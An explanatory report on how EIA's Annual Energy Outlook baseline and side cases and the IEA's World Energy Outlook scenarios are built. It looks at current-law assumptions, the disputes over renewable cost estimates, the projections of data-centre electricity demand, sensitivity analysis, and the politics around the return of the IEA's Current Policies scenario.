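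EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) repealed all of the agency's greenhouse gas standards for road vehicles on February 12, 2026, after EIA's December cut-off but before EIA published its outlook on April 8. The baseline therefore still included the vehicle standards behind its large electric fleet. As a best estimate, its share of electric cars was probably already too high when it was published.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since weakened the power plant standards in the baseline too. On September 14, the head of the agency signed a partial repeal, and the agency proposed to remove the rest, according to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*. When EIA ran its model without these standards, coal supplied about 5% of electricity in 2050, compared with less than 1% when they were included.

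### From "forecasts" to "Counterfactual Baseline"

EIA has changed how it describes this case several times. In the preface to the *Annual Energy Outlook 2004*, it used "forecast" and "projection" almost interchangeably. It presented "midterm forecasts" and called the projections "business-as-usual trend forecasts", given known technology and current laws, but also said they were not statements of what will happen.

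By 2012, the phrase had become "business-as-usual trend estimate". In a May 2016 article headlined "EIA's Annual Energy Outlook is a projection, not a prediction", EIA wrote that it did not intend the Reference case as a most likely prediction of the future. But the 2025 Outlook still used the phrase "business-as-usual trends", which readers could easily take to mean what will normally happen.

The 2026 edition replaced the name "Reference case" with "Counterfactual Baseline case". In a footnote, EIA explained that people had often taken the Reference case for its "preferred, safest, or most likely case", when its purpose had always been to help explain the other cases. EIA did not change how it constructs the case. A table of economic assumptions in the 2026 documentation still has rows labelled "Reference Case".

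The new name describes the baseline's laws more accurately than its other inputs. A counterfactual is contrary to fact, as is a world where the repealed vehicle standards remain in force. But EIA writes that it expects the 1.7% rate of economic growth and anticipates steady gains in productivity. EIA keeps laws in the baseline whether or not they are likely to last, while it appears to find the economic inputs plausible. This mix may be one reason readers took the whole case for a forecast, and a new name alone may not stop them.

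### Whether a baseline can be neutral

EIA described the Reference case as "policy-neutral" in 2004, 2012 and 2025, but the introduction to the 2026 outlook no longer uses the phrase. The description is fair in the sense that EIA applies the same cut-off date to every party's measures. For example, the 2026 baseline includes vehicle and power plant standards from the Biden administration as well as the tax law that President Trump signed in 2025.

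A consistent rule still leaves many decisions to the analysts. Federal fuel economy standards for cars were still law in December 2025, but Congress had cut the penalty for breaking them to $0. EIA treated them as if they were not in force. That is probably realistic, but it depends on a judgement about how carmakers respond to a rule without a penalty, as well as on what the law requires.

EIA also had to decide how to treat executive orders. President Trump had halted permits and leases for offshore wind, so EIA delayed the deadlines for state offshore wind targets and reduced the capacity they required. It left out other orders on nuclear power and coal because they lacked the detail needed to model them. It also left out the White House goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, since agencies were still working out how to reach it. Nuclear capacity stays flat in most of the 2026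 cases, which mainly reflects EIA's decision not to model a goal without specific plans behind it.

The baseline only partly reflects new import tariffs. EIA included some of their general economic effects through the S&P model, but not the higher prices they may cause for solar panels and batteries. On its own, this omission makes solar power look cheaper than it would be under the law as it stood.

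Modellers also have to choose how long the trends in a baseline continue, because past data rarely show this. EIA assumes that the number of servers for artificial intelligence grows exponentially until 2040 and linearly after that. In a side case, the exponential growth continues to 2050, and data centre servers use 84% more electricity that year than in the baseline. Both versions extend a past trend, and current law gives no reason to prefer either one.

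For oil and gas, EIA generally leaves out innovations that do not yet exist. This is cautious, but estimates of recoverable shale oil and gas have generally risen as companies drilled more. EIA warns that the estimates may also be too high, because analysts sometimes assume that a whole rock formation will perform as well as one part of it, so it is harder to tell whether the baseline is likely to be too high or too low.

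EIA's baseline holds current laws fixed, which is difficult to reconcile with its assumption that gas investors take possible policy changes into account. EIA adds three percentage points to the cost of borrowing and equity for new combined-cycle gas plants, partly because future policies could shorten the time in which owners recover their money. This raises its average discount rate for a new plant from about 7% to almost 10%, which increases the annual cost of capital by more than a quarter if the owners pay off the plant over 30 years.

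This is defensible because lenders do worry about future policy. Removing the adder would also be a judgement, since EIA would then be assuming that investors trust every current law to last. EIA adds the same three points for wind, solar and battery projects while their tax credits last, because new rules on foreign components make it uncertain which projects qualify. Until the credits end, the two adders partly offset each other when gas competes with renewables.

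Even technical improvements to a model can shift its results toward one fuel. For the 2026 outlook, EIA changed its electricity model to group the hours of the year by the demand that remains after wind and solar have supplied what they can. As a result, less solar power is available in the hours when electricity is expensive, so solar plants earn less and the model projects more gas generation. The new method may well be more realistic, but someone comparing the 2025 and 2026 baselines could mistake part of its effect for an effect of new laws.

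### The dispute over wind and solar costs

The longest argument about the baseline's neutrality concerns renewable energy. During the 2010s, advocates of wind and solar power complained that EIA used outdated costs and therefore projected too little growth. The Energy and Policy Institute, one of these critics, said EIA took two years to answer a letter from clean energy experts. It also objected to a projection in which almost no one installed solar panels for 12 years after 2016. The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet, quoted Michael Goggin of the American Wind Energy Association accusing EIA of "consistent systemic bias".

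The journalist Michael Grunwald, quoted by Green Building Advisor, criticized EIA for assuming that policies will not change, although they do. He also called its models "prisoners of the past". In 2009, wind power was expensive and the United States had very little solar power, so EIA projected slow growth. The price of solar power then fell by more than 80% in six years, and installations increased more than twentyfold.

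Leaving out a future tax credit is consistent with the current-law rule, and readers can allow for it if they know that Congress may extend the credit. An outdated cost assumption is an error even if the law stays the same, and it can distort comparisons between cases. If the model overstates the cost of solar power, a modest subsidy may appear to achieve nothing when it would actually make many projects profitable. Some complaints mixed the two problems. For example, the pause in solar installations after 2016 was probably due in part to the tax credit, which was then set to shrink or expire at the end of that year.

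EIA replied in March 2016 with a review of its own record, *Wind and Solar Data Projections from the U.S. Energy Information Administration*. It acknowledged that its renewable energy data were often criticized and addressed claims that it consistently projected too little wind and solar capacity. For the 2016 outlook, EIA also lowered the costs it used for wind and solar relative to those for other power plants. In a separate article, EIA argued that lower costs increase the share of renewables in its projections, but that policy remained "a dominant driver" of their growth over the next decade.

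The critics were not satisfied. CleanTechnica (2016), a news site that supports clean energy, wanted EIA to explain the main faults in its earlier work before asking readers to trust its reviews. Advanced Energy United's *EIA, Me, and the Art of Being Wrong* treated the March report as an admission of error, "at least sort of". EIA's emphasis on policy also supports the critics in one respect, because if policy matters that much, a baseline that lets every tax credit expire on schedule will be especially unreliable as a forecast of renewables, even with perfect cost data.

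Cost assumptions in EIA's 2026 outlook are still a matter of judgement. With a learning rate of 1%, a tenfold increase in onshore wind capacity would cut the cost of a new wind farm by only about 3%. EIA also assumes that research will cut costs by at least 0.19% a year, or roughly 5% by 2050. These small reductions are reasonable if wind turbines are close to their final form, but the baseline would miss another large fall in cost like the one after 2009. Not all of EIA's cost assumptions disadvantage renewables. It recently raised its assumed costs for gas turbines, for example.

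By 2026, opponents of climate regulation were also objecting to the baseline. The Institute for Energy Research pointed out that it included "Biden's tailpipe emissions rule", which the institute's side of the debate had just succeeded in removing. The complaint differs from those of the wind and solar advocates, but it arises from the same current-law rule, which at that time kept the tailpipe policy in the baseline.

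### Plans for a new model

EIA has been developing a possible successor to NEMS, called Project BlueSky. According to EIA's *BlueSky Prototype*, the new model will eventually produce both the AEO and the agency's international outlook. EIA wants it to handle rapid innovation, new policies and changes in what consumers want, along with the practical obstacles that slow the adoption of risky technologies. The prototype is modular, so analysts can replace parts of it, and EIA has published the code.

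EIA has also published the code of NEMS, which lets outsiders change a disputed assumption and see how much it affects the results, though doing so is difficult. In *EIA releases NEMS open source*, EIA staff warned that dozens of developers had worked on the model over about 30 years. Much of it was in Fortran, an old programming language, it required several commercial software packages, and its files mixed data with code. EIA has since used Python, a more common language, to rewrite most of the code that connects the modules, and has removed many of the commercial dependencies.

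BlueSky's progress is less clear. Its public code last changed in April 2025, according to a June 2026 record by Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. The plans EIA describes in the 2026 outlook are for NEMS itself. EIA intends to move more modules to Python and connect NEMS more closely to its international models. It is also working on cases with much higher and lower economic growth than before, including some in which energy use and the economy grow at more similar rates.

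## What side cases show when population, prices and technology vary

Statisticians call the method behind EIA's side cases one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. Its main advantage, as *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) explains, is that any difference from the baseline run must come from the input the analyst changed. The method also suits a model that has to search for a solution, because analysts already know that the baseline run converges, and changing one input is less likely to prevent convergence than changing several.

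In the foreword to the *Annual Energy Outlook* (2023), EIA's administrator called each core side case "a one-factor change". But a factor can be a group of inputs, as the ten side cases of the 2026 outlook show.

| Side case | What EIA changes | One result |
|---|---|---|
| High Economic Growth | Economy grows 2.2% a year, not 1.7% | Energy use in 2050 about 5% above 2025 |
| Low Economic Growth | Economy grows 1.2% a year | 352 million people in 2050 |
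| High Oil and Gas Supply | Recovery and technical progress 50% higher | 18.7 million barrels of crude a day in 2050 |
| Low Oil and Gas Supply | Recovery and technical progress 50% lower | 6.4 million barrels of crude a day in 2050 |
| High Zero-carbon Technology Cost | Construction costs stay at their 2025 level | Solar capacity in the Southeast grows about twofold |
| Low Zero-carbon Technology Cost | Costs fall to 40% below the baseline by 2050 | Solar capacity in the Southeast grows five- to sevenfold |
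| High Electricity Demand | AI servers multiply faster and gain less efficiency | Servers use 818 billion kilowatt-hours in 2050 |
| Alternative Electricity | No 2024 power plant standards | Coal supplies about 5% of electricity in 2050 |
| Alternative Transportation | No vehicle standards for model years from 2027 | Electric cars are about 18% of the fleet in 2050 |
| Combination | Neither set of standards | Carbon dioxide emissions fall only 11% by 2050 |

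### Population and economic growth

In the two growth cases, EIA changes population and productivity together. The United States has 382 million people in 2050 in the high case and 352 million in the low case, a gap of about 9%. The gap in the size of the economy is about 28%, mostly because labour productivity grows by 2.4% a year in the high case and 1.4% in the low case. No run separates the two causes. For instance, EIA did not model low population with high productivity, as in a country with little immigration and rapid automation.

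Energy use follows economic growth only loosely in these runs. In the high case, the economy grows by about 72% by 2050 and energy use by about 5%. EIA assumes in every case that efficient equipment will keep replacing older equipment, as it has for the past 25 years, so the growth cases cannot show what would happen if that trend weakened. Some activities respond more, such as truck freight, which follows industrial output. It grows by around 20% in most cases and by 10% to 35% across all of them.

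"High" and "low" are relative to EIA's baseline. The American economy grew by 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2025, the same rate as in the High Economic Growth case. Someone who expects the next 25 years to resemble the last 25 would consider that case ordinary.

### Oil and gas supply, and fuel prices

In the supply cases, EIA raises or lowers three things by 50%: the oil or gas that a new shale well eventually yields, the undiscovered resources in Alaska and offshore, and the rate of technical progress. In the high case, it also adds pipeline and export capacity, because the extra oil could not otherwise reach buyers.

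American crude production was 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025. In most of the 2026 cases, it is between 12.4 and 12.7 million in 2050. It is 18.7 million in the high supply case and 6.4 million in the low one, about 50% above and below the other cases, which is almost the same percentage by which the assumptions differ. Natural gas production responds less evenly. It is 174 billion cubic feet a day in the high case, 15% above the top of the range in most other cases, and 82 billion in the low case, 38% below the bottom of that range.

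Fuel prices are lower when supply is high and higher when it is low. Brent crude stays between $48 and $74 a barrel in the high supply case, compared with $53 to $87 in the baseline. In the low supply case, it exceeds $87 for half of the period and reaches about $107 in 2050. Natural gas prices vary much more, from below $3 per million British thermal units with high supply to above $10 with low supply. Oil is traded on a world market, so foreign producers can make up for some of the lost American output. The price of gas depends mainly on supply and demand within North America, as EIA explained when it ran similar cases for its 2012 outlook.

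In the low supply case, expensive gas affects the rest of the energy system. Companies build more than five times as much new wind capacity as in the high supply case, and new nuclear plants become worth building in the 2040s. Exports of liquefied natural gas decline, which happens in no other case. These effects would be hard to work out without a model.

Side cases can also show that similar headline results have different causes. Namovicz compared three cases from the 2022 outlook, one with low oil and gas supply, one with cheap renewables and one with a carbon fee of $15 a ton, and found roughly the same growth in renewables in all three. But in 2050, power stations emitted about half as much carbon dioxide in the carbon fee case as in the cheap renewables case. A planner who asks for "a high-renewables scenario" therefore has to specify what makes renewables grow.

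The 2026 outlook has no side case that varies the world oil price directly. The 2025 outlook had two, with Brent at $157 and $48 in 2050, compared with $91 in its baseline. Without such cases, the highest 2050 price in the 2026 outlook is about $107. EIA published this narrower range while the closure of the Strait of Hormuz was disrupting the oil market. The range narrowed because EIA ran different cases, so it is not evidence that the oil price has become easier to predict.

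### The cost of zero-carbon technology

In the technology cost cases, EIA changes the construction costs of solar, wind, hydropower, geothermal, biomass and nuclear plants, batteries, and the electrolysers that make hydrogen. These costs either stay at their 2025 level or fall faster than in the baseline, reaching 40% below baseline costs by 2050. Cheap technology and expensive gas have similar effects on solar power. In the Southeast, solar capacity grows five- to sevenfold in either case, but only about twofold if renewables stay expensive or gas becomes very cheap.

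EIA's low-cost case is further from the baseline than its high-cost case. The baseline assumes that onshore wind will become only slightly cheaper, so holding its cost flat makes much less difference than cutting it by 40%. EIA also reduces fixed operating costs in the low-cost case but leaves them unchanged in the high-cost case. A larger response to the low-cost case would therefore not prove that renewables are more likely to exceed the baseline than to fall short of it.

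A reader could easily draw that conclusion from Namovicz's slides. One is headed "much more 'up side' to renewable penetration than 'down side'", and the upper line on its chart comes from a case with a $35 carbon fee. That fee strongly favours renewables, and EIA included no equally strong policy against them in the chart.

### The data-centre case

The High Electricity Demand case assumes that the number of servers in data centres, especially those that run artificial intelligence, grows exponentially until 2050, ten years longer than in the baseline. EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) puts server electricity use in 2050 at 446 billion kilowatt-hours at the low end of the range, roughly the baseline result, and 818 billion in the side case. The second figure is 84% above the baseline and more than 16 times the 2020 level. The United States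 used 4,195 billion kilowatt-hours in total in 2025, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026).

The servers also need more cooling, which adds 84 billion kilowatt-hours. Total electricity use grows by 1.6% a year, slightly faster than the 1.5% in the High Economic Growth case, so a change in one kind of equipment adds about as much demand as faster growth across the entire economy.

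EIA changes more than the growth curve in this case. In the baseline, it assumes that after 2040 efficiency gains beyond the historical trend will cut servers' average power draw by 10% every three years, but it drops this assumption in the side case. Ten years of such cuts would lower power draw by about 30%, so leaving them out raises it by about 42%, close to the 40% difference in AI servers' power draw that EIA reports. EIA also assumes 113 million servers of all types instead of 60 million, and an AI share of 60% instead of 30%.

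Multiplying these differences gives an increase far larger than 84%, so a reader cannot use them to work out how much each contributes. EIA's description of the case lists server consumption in 2050 as 800 and 1,440 billion kilowatt-hours for the two cases, well above the published results of 446 and 818 billion. The ratio between the cases is about the same in both sets of figures, so it looks more reliable than the level of either case.

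The case shows that electricity demand is very sensitive to assumptions about AI, but EIA does not say how likely it is that the number of AI servers will grow exponentially for another 25 years. Nor did it run an opposite case, in which companies buy fewer servers than expected or chips become efficient sooner. The published range of 446 to 818 billion kilowatt-hours therefore starts at roughly the baseline and extends upwards. Someone who sees only the range could easily mistake 446 billion for a minimum, although EIA has given no reason to rule out lower consumption.

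### Changing two things at once

Adding up the effects of separate side cases works only if the changes do not interact. If *Y*₀ is the baseline result, *Y*ₐ and *Y*ᵦ are the results of two separate changes, and *Y*ₐᵦ is the result of making both, then

interaction = *Y*ₐᵦ − *Y*ₐ − *Y*ᵦ + *Y*₀

The Combination case removes both the vehicle standards and the power plant standards, and any interaction between the two changes is too small to see in EIA's rounded figures for petroleum, coal and electric cars. Without the vehicle standards, petroleum use in 2050 is 17% above the baseline, with or without the power plant standards. Without the power plant standards, power plants burn about 150 million short tons of coal in 2050 instead of almost none, with or without the vehicle standards. The share of electric cars is the same in the Combination case as in the Alternative Transportation case.

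One set of standards mainly affects coal and the other mainly affects oil. Both affect the electricity market, where sales are 9% lower without the vehicle standards, but coal use hardly changes as a result. Their effects on carbon dioxide emissions add up, and emissions fall less in the Combination case than in any other.

Other pairs of inputs are more likely to interact. Suppose a company will build a wind farm only if wind power costs less than gas power, and that wind power costs $50 per megawatt-hour and gas power costs $40.

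| | Gas at $40 | Gas at $48 |
|---|---|---|
| Wind at $50 | No wind farm | No wind farm |
| Wind at $42 | No wind farm | Wind farm |

From the baseline in the top left, changing either price alone has no effect on whether the company builds, but changing both reverses the decision. EIA reports "tight cost competition" between gas and renewables for new plants, so thresholds like this one probably matter in its model. Yet none of the 2026 cases combines low gas supply with cheap renewables.

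In 2023, EIA varied economic growth and technology costs together. Projected carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 were 25% below their 2005 level with high growth and expensive zero-carbon technology, 38% below with low growth and cheap technology, and 33% below in the baseline. The cases that changed only one factor would have given a narrower range. In a footnote, EIA said it had not explicitly considered how growth and technology costs might be correlated or interact. If fast growth usually comes with fast innovation, for example, a future with high growth and no fall in technology costs is less plausible than it looks on the chart.

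The same change can have the opposite effect under a different baseline. In the 2026 outlook, emissions are lowest in the Low Oil and Gas Supply case. But when Namovicz compared power sector emissions in four cases from 2022, including the baseline, they were highest with low oil and gas supply. The two comparisons cover different emissions, but coal probably explains much of the difference. Van Wagener (2018) reported in *Oil and Natural Gas Resources and Technology* that expensive gas led power companies to burn more coal in the 2018 outlook, and that total coal production to 2050 was 15% higher with low supply than in the baseline. In the 2026 baseline, the power plant standards rule out that switch by requiring coal plants without carbon capture to convert to gas or retire by 2038.

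This matters more now that the Environmental Protection Agency has begun to repeal those standards. EIA kept them in its growth, supply, technology cost and data-centre cases, so no case shows how a data-centre boom would affect coal use without them.

### Chosen steps and clustered results

EIA did not base the 50% steps in its supply cases on an estimate of how wrong its assumptions might be. Van Wagener wrote that the high and low cases "do not represent upper and lower bounds" for supply, and EIA said in 2012 that its shale gas cases "do not represent a confidence interval". It used 50% steps in 2018, 2022, 2025 and 2026, although eight years of drilling should have changed what it knew about the resource. Namovicz said that analysts chose the high and low oil price paths by judgement.

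The expected production of a shale well can change by more than 50%, and in individual formations it has changed by much more. In the Eagle Ford in Texas, the average amount of oil that EIA expected a horizontal well to produce over its lifetime rose from about 50,000 barrels in 2008 to more than 200,000 in 2014. That growth came early in the formation's development, as companies found the best areas and improved their methods, and a national average would not rise so fast.

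Fixed steps also make it hard to rank the inputs by importance. Oil production responds far more to the supply cases than to the growth cases, but EIA changes well yields by 50% in the supply cases and the growth rate by half a percentage point in the growth cases. Readers would need to know whether the two steps are equally likely to judge which uncertainty matters more.

Gas prices cluster in the 2026 outlook much as they did in 2022. Synapse Energy notes in *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* that they follow very similar paths in every case except the two supply cases, the only ones that change assumptions about American geology. The other eight side cases all use the same model, so their similar results are not eight independent estimates.

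Cases can also agree because they all share an assumption. Nuclear output stays fairly flat in most cases, but EIA says that its model is not suited to judging experimental reactors. Coal exports rise by about 20% in every case, but every case assumes that no country restricts the coal trade. EIA writes that some ranges of outcomes "appear robust under multiple scenarios", but it tested only ten changes, which did not include a trade war or a cheap new reactor.

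### Global sensitivity analysis

EIA's inputs for economic growth, oil and gas supply, and technology costs each have a high and a low setting besides the baseline. Data-centre demand and the two sets of standards each have one alternative. These settings allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 combinations, of which EIA ran 11.

Global sensitivity analysis covers more of these possibilities. Analysts give each input a range of values and usually a probability distribution, vary all the inputs together over many runs, and then work out how much of the variation in the result comes from each one. *Scaling Analysis in a Multi-Energy System* (2024) describes two common measures. The first-order index gives the effect of one input alone:

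*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

Here *Y* is the result and *X*ᵢ is the input. If the inputs are independent, *S*ᵢ is the share of the variance in *Y* that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of *X*ᵢ. The total-effect index also includes the input's interactions with all the other inputs.

If each price in the wind farm example is equally likely to take either value, each has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total effect of 2/3, and the remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction. One-at-a-time analysis had put both effects at zero. Interactions matter much less in the earlier example, where energy demand was population × income × energy intensity. Energy intensity alone accounts for about 58% of the variance, income for 37% and population for 4%, which leaves less than 1% for interactions. For a model like that, changing one input at a time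 misses little about which inputs matter.

These methods are not widely known outside their field. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of investment research, says that most practitioners understand sensitivity analysis as changing one variable while holding the others fixed. Energy researchers do use the fuller methods. *Detail or uncertainty* (2022), for example, applies global sensitivity analysis to energy system models.

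EIA faces considerable practical obstacles. NEMS can take many passes to solve a single year, and runs that change several inputs at once are less likely to converge. EIA would also still be limited to three growth scenarios.

Researchers can reduce the computing time with an emulator, a fast statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of full model runs. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) uses emulators. It also repeats the one-at-a-time tests with the other inputs held at different values, which is a simpler but partial remedy. EIA could repeat its tests in this way by running its supply and data-centre cases both with and without the power plant standards.

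Even a full global analysis depends on the ranges that analysts choose. If well yields could realistically double but the analysts let them rise by only 50%, the results will understate the importance of geology, however many times they run the model.

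## The International Energy Agency's policy and target scenarios

Unlike EIA's one-factor side cases, the IEA's scenarios differ from one another in several ways at once. For each scenario, the agency decides which policies to count and how quickly new equipment can spread. It does not call any of them its baseline, although S&P Global has referred to the "base case" of an earlier edition.

The IEA gives all its scenarios the same population and the same economic growth, which averages 3% a year from 2024 to 2030. Faster growth therefore cannot explain why oil demand is higher in one scenario than in another. But using a single growth path also leaves out a large source of uncertainty, which the EIA covers at least partly with its two growth cases.

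### Which policies count

For the Current Policies Scenario, the IEA reads each country's existing legislation in detail. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) lists rules on power markets, fuel taxes and subsidies, renewable energy auctions, building codes and appliance standards among those covered. For the Stated Policies Scenario, the agency adds measures that governments have firmly planned but not yet adopted. It finds them in draft laws, proposed regulations, budgets and strategy documents, and in the multi-year development plans that many poorer countries publish. It then judges whether markets, infrastructure and finance would allow each plan to succeed, so a country can miss its target in this scenario or reach it late.

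The IEA also counts governments' plans to loosen policy. By its definitions, a repeal that a government has proposed but not completed is included in Stated Policies but not in Current Policies, so Stated Policies assumes the weaker climate policy in such cases. When the 2025 edition came out, the US had proposed repealing its power plant standards but had not completed the repeal.

The IEA and EIA define current policy differently. In EIA's baseline, a measure with an end date expires on schedule. The IEA's Current Policies scenario keeps the measure going without making it stricter, while Stated Policies also tightens it in line with past ambition. For example, Japan's standards are meant to cut the fuel use of new cars from 5 litres per 100 kilometres in 2016 to about 4 in 2030, and new cars reach that level in both scenarios. After 2030, they stay at about 4 litres in Current Policies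 but improve to about 3 by 2050 in Stated Policies, a 25% difference that results from how each scenario extends the standard.

The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario has no such rule for selecting policies, because it starts from the goal.

### Oil demand, emissions and warming

The 2025 edition gives these results for the three main scenarios.

| | Current Policies | Stated Policies | Net Zero |
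|---|---|---|---|
| World oil demand | Rises to 113 million barrels a day in 2050 | Levels off at 102 million around 2030, then slowly declines | Declines |
| Total energy demand by 2035 | Up 15% | Up 8% | Down |
| Electricity demand by 2035 | Up about 40% | Up about 40% | Up more than 50% |
| Electric share of new car sales | Levels off at about 40% after 2035 | Above 50% by 2035 | Much faster growth |
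| Energy-related carbon dioxide | Stays near 38 billion tonnes a year | Below 30 billion by 2050 | Net zero in 2050 |
| Warming | 2.9°C in 2100 and still rising | 2.5°C in 2100 | Peaks at about 1.65°C, below 1.5°C by 2100 |

Oil demand in Current Policies grows from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 105 million in 2035, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). That is well below the 123 million that OPEC's long-term outlook reaches by mid-century. Even in Current Policies, coal use falls to a fifth below today's level by 2050, while gas use rises by 31%, as Evans reported in an earlier analysis.

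The scenarios differ much less in the near term. Warming regularly exceeds 1.5°C by around 2030 in all of them, and the IEA says weather-related risks diverge only after 2035. Electricity demand grows by about the same amount in Current Policies and Stated Policies.

People use more energy in the Current Policies Scenario, but IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) cautions that this does not mean they enjoy more heating, cooling and travel. Efficiency improves more slowly there, so cooling a room to the same temperature takes more electricity. Energy prices are also slightly higher, and people drive somewhat less as a result.

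### Separating policy from technology

The IEA's Current Policies scenario differs from Stated Policies both in which laws it includes and in assuming slower progress in overcoming technical and practical barriers. New technologies tend to spread more slowly than they have in recent years because they are held back by weak grids, a lack of finance, limited government capacity or the end of policy support. For this reason, the agency rejects the label "business as usual" for the scenario.

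In the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, power companies keep adding solar panels at about today's rate of 540 gigawatts a year until 2035. The IEA describes the scenario as showing what happens if solar and wind power are hard to connect to the grid and their deployment stagnates. A shortage of panels is unlikely to be the reason, since factories in 2024 could have made more than twice as many as were installed. Coal use falls more slowly when solar and wind deployment stagnates, so at least part of the scenario's extra coal use is due to something other than missing climate laws.

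Separating the two effects would require four runs, and the IEA publishes only two of them. The numbers below are invented, with oil demand in Current Policies set at 100.

| | Slow technology uptake | Faster technology uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted policies only | 100 (Current Policies) | 95 |
| Enacted and planned policies | 97 | 88 (Stated Policies) |

The total gap is 12. The planned policies reduce demand by 3 with slow uptake, or a quarter of the gap, and by 7 with faster uptake, or 58% of the gap. They have a larger effect with faster uptake because of an interaction like the one in the wind farm example. For instance, a subsidy for electric cars leads to more purchases where there are plenty of chargers. Without the two missing runs, nobody can tell how much of the real gap comes from policy.

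Even four runs would not separate the causes completely, because policy affects how fast technology spreads. The IEA lists "the absence of continued policy support" among the constraints on new technologies in Current Policies. Slow permitting holds back grid projects, and a government could speed it up.

### Working backwards from a goal

Energy analysts developed the method behind the Net Zero scenario in the 1970s and 1980s. Many official studies at the time projected demand from past growth and estimated how many power stations a country would need to meet it. In 1976, the American physicist Amory Lovins proposed starting instead from an energy system based on efficiency and renewable sources, and working back to the choices that would lead there. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named this approach "backcasting" in 1982. He wanted analysts to test whether a desirable future was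 physically achievable and what policies it would require, more than whether it was likely.

The IEA began publishing its Net Zero scenario in 2021, when the presidency of that year's UN climate summit asked what limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean for the energy sector. The scenario must also achieve universal access to modern energy and large cuts in air pollution. The IEA acknowledges that other paths could reach the same goals.

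The agency updates the scenario every year but keeps 2050 as the date for net zero, so any delay in cutting emissions increases both the total emitted and the annual cuts needed later. If emissions fall in a straight line from 38 billion tonnes in 2024 to zero in 2050, they total 38 × 26 ÷ 2 = 494 billion tonnes. If they instead stay at 38 billion tonnes a year until 2030 and then fall in a straight line to zero in 2050, they total 228 + 380 = 608 billion tonnes, or 23% more. The annual cut rises from about 1.5 billion tonnes to 1.9 billion. The IEA's own path is not a straight line, but delay has the same effect on it.

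Warming depends largely on total emissions, so the scenario's peak temperature keeps rising. It was just below 1.6°C in the 2024 edition, about 1.65°C in 2025 and, according to Evans, 1.7°C in 2026. To bring the temperature back below 1.5°C by 2100, the scenario relies on widespread removal of carbon dioxide from the air, with technologies that the IEA calls "currently unproven at large scale".

A successful run of this kind shows that at least one path to the goal exists under the model's assumptions about costs, resources and how fast industries can build. This is informative because the search could have failed. The run also provides a standard for measuring progress. For example, governments agreed at the 2023 climate summit to improve energy efficiency by 4% a year, but it improves by only 2% a year in Stated Policies. The Net Zero scenario also gives some idea of how much would have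 to change, with renewables supplying about 84% of the world's energy in 2050, according to the IEF.

In the IEA's net-zero scenario, emissions reach net zero in 2050 because the IEA required them to, so the result is not evidence that they will. It also does not establish that the path is politically feasible. The model can calculate how a carbon price affects coal use, but not whether a parliament would vote for the price or keep it after an election. The IEA has conceded that the required cuts are "stretching feasibility to its limits", and a solution in the model does not prove that they are achievable in practice.

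In 2025 the agency added a second target scenario, ACCESS, which deals with this problem more directly. In it, everyone in the world has electricity by 2035 and clean cooking by 2040. The IEA looked at how fast countries have expanded access and built a path for each country from the best examples. About 80 million people a year gain electricity, and much of the clean cooking uses liquefied petroleum gas, a fossil fuel. Rates that countries have already achieved are better evidence of feasibility than a model solution alone, but they do not show that about 100 countries could all match the best performers at once.

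A finding from a target scenario can also sound like advice. If oil demand falls fast enough to meet a climate goal, companies need to develop fewer new fields. That conclusion depends on the goal, so it gives no reason to stop investing to someone who doubts that governments will pursue it. In the Current Policies Scenario, the world needs 25 million barrels a day of new supply projects by 2035.

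### The removal and return of Current Policies

Current Policies was a regular part of the outlook until 2019. The IEA dropped it from the 2020 edition, saying it was "difficult to imagine" such a path "prevailing in today's circumstances". Five years later, the agency instead attributed the decision to turmoil in energy markets and rapid policy changes during the pandemic. *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025), a Financial Times article published in the Irish Times, adds that campaigners had complained that the scenario understated the growth of renewable energy.

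When the IEA restored the scenario in November 2025, it said there was "merit in revisiting" it now that the pandemic and the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had passed. It also said that the outlook had become more uncertain and that its member governments had expressed interest in multiple scenarios. According to New Energy World, Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, told reporters that government policies "diverge substantially" and that the added scenarios would give policymakers a framework.

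The United States, which provides 14% of the IEA's budget, had been pressing for a change. A House of Representatives committee called for the scenario's return in 2024. In July 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, described the IEA's projections of a peak in fossil fuel use as "total nonsense" and said the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw its support. Politico, which Evans quotes, reported "a ratcheted-up US pressure campaign" that month.

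The IEA denies that it brought the scenario back because of this pressure, and it is hard for outsiders to tell. The end of the pandemic would have justified restoring the scenario a year or two earlier, but the change in US policy in 2025 made government policies diverge more, so Birol's explanation also fits the timing. The two explanations may overlap, since the United States is one of the member governments that the IEA consulted.

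In 2025 the agency also left out the Announced Pledges Scenario, in which every country meets its climate targets in full and on time, because many governments had not yet submitted their new targets. Stated Policies had been the least ambitious of the three main scenarios on climate in the 2024 edition, but after the two changes it was in the middle. A reader who assumes the middle scenario is the most likely would have chosen Announced Pledges in 2024 and Stated Policies in 2025, without any new evidence about which was more probable.

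### The argument over realism

The Current Policies scenario drew more comment than any other part of the 2025 outlook, as Dourian notes. Supporters welcomed it as a return to reality. Atkinson and Sieminski (2026) called it "a more realistic baseline" than the other scenarios. Their paper, *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, was written for the National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank. Atkinson used to run the IEA's oil industry and markets division, and Sieminski is a former head of EIA.

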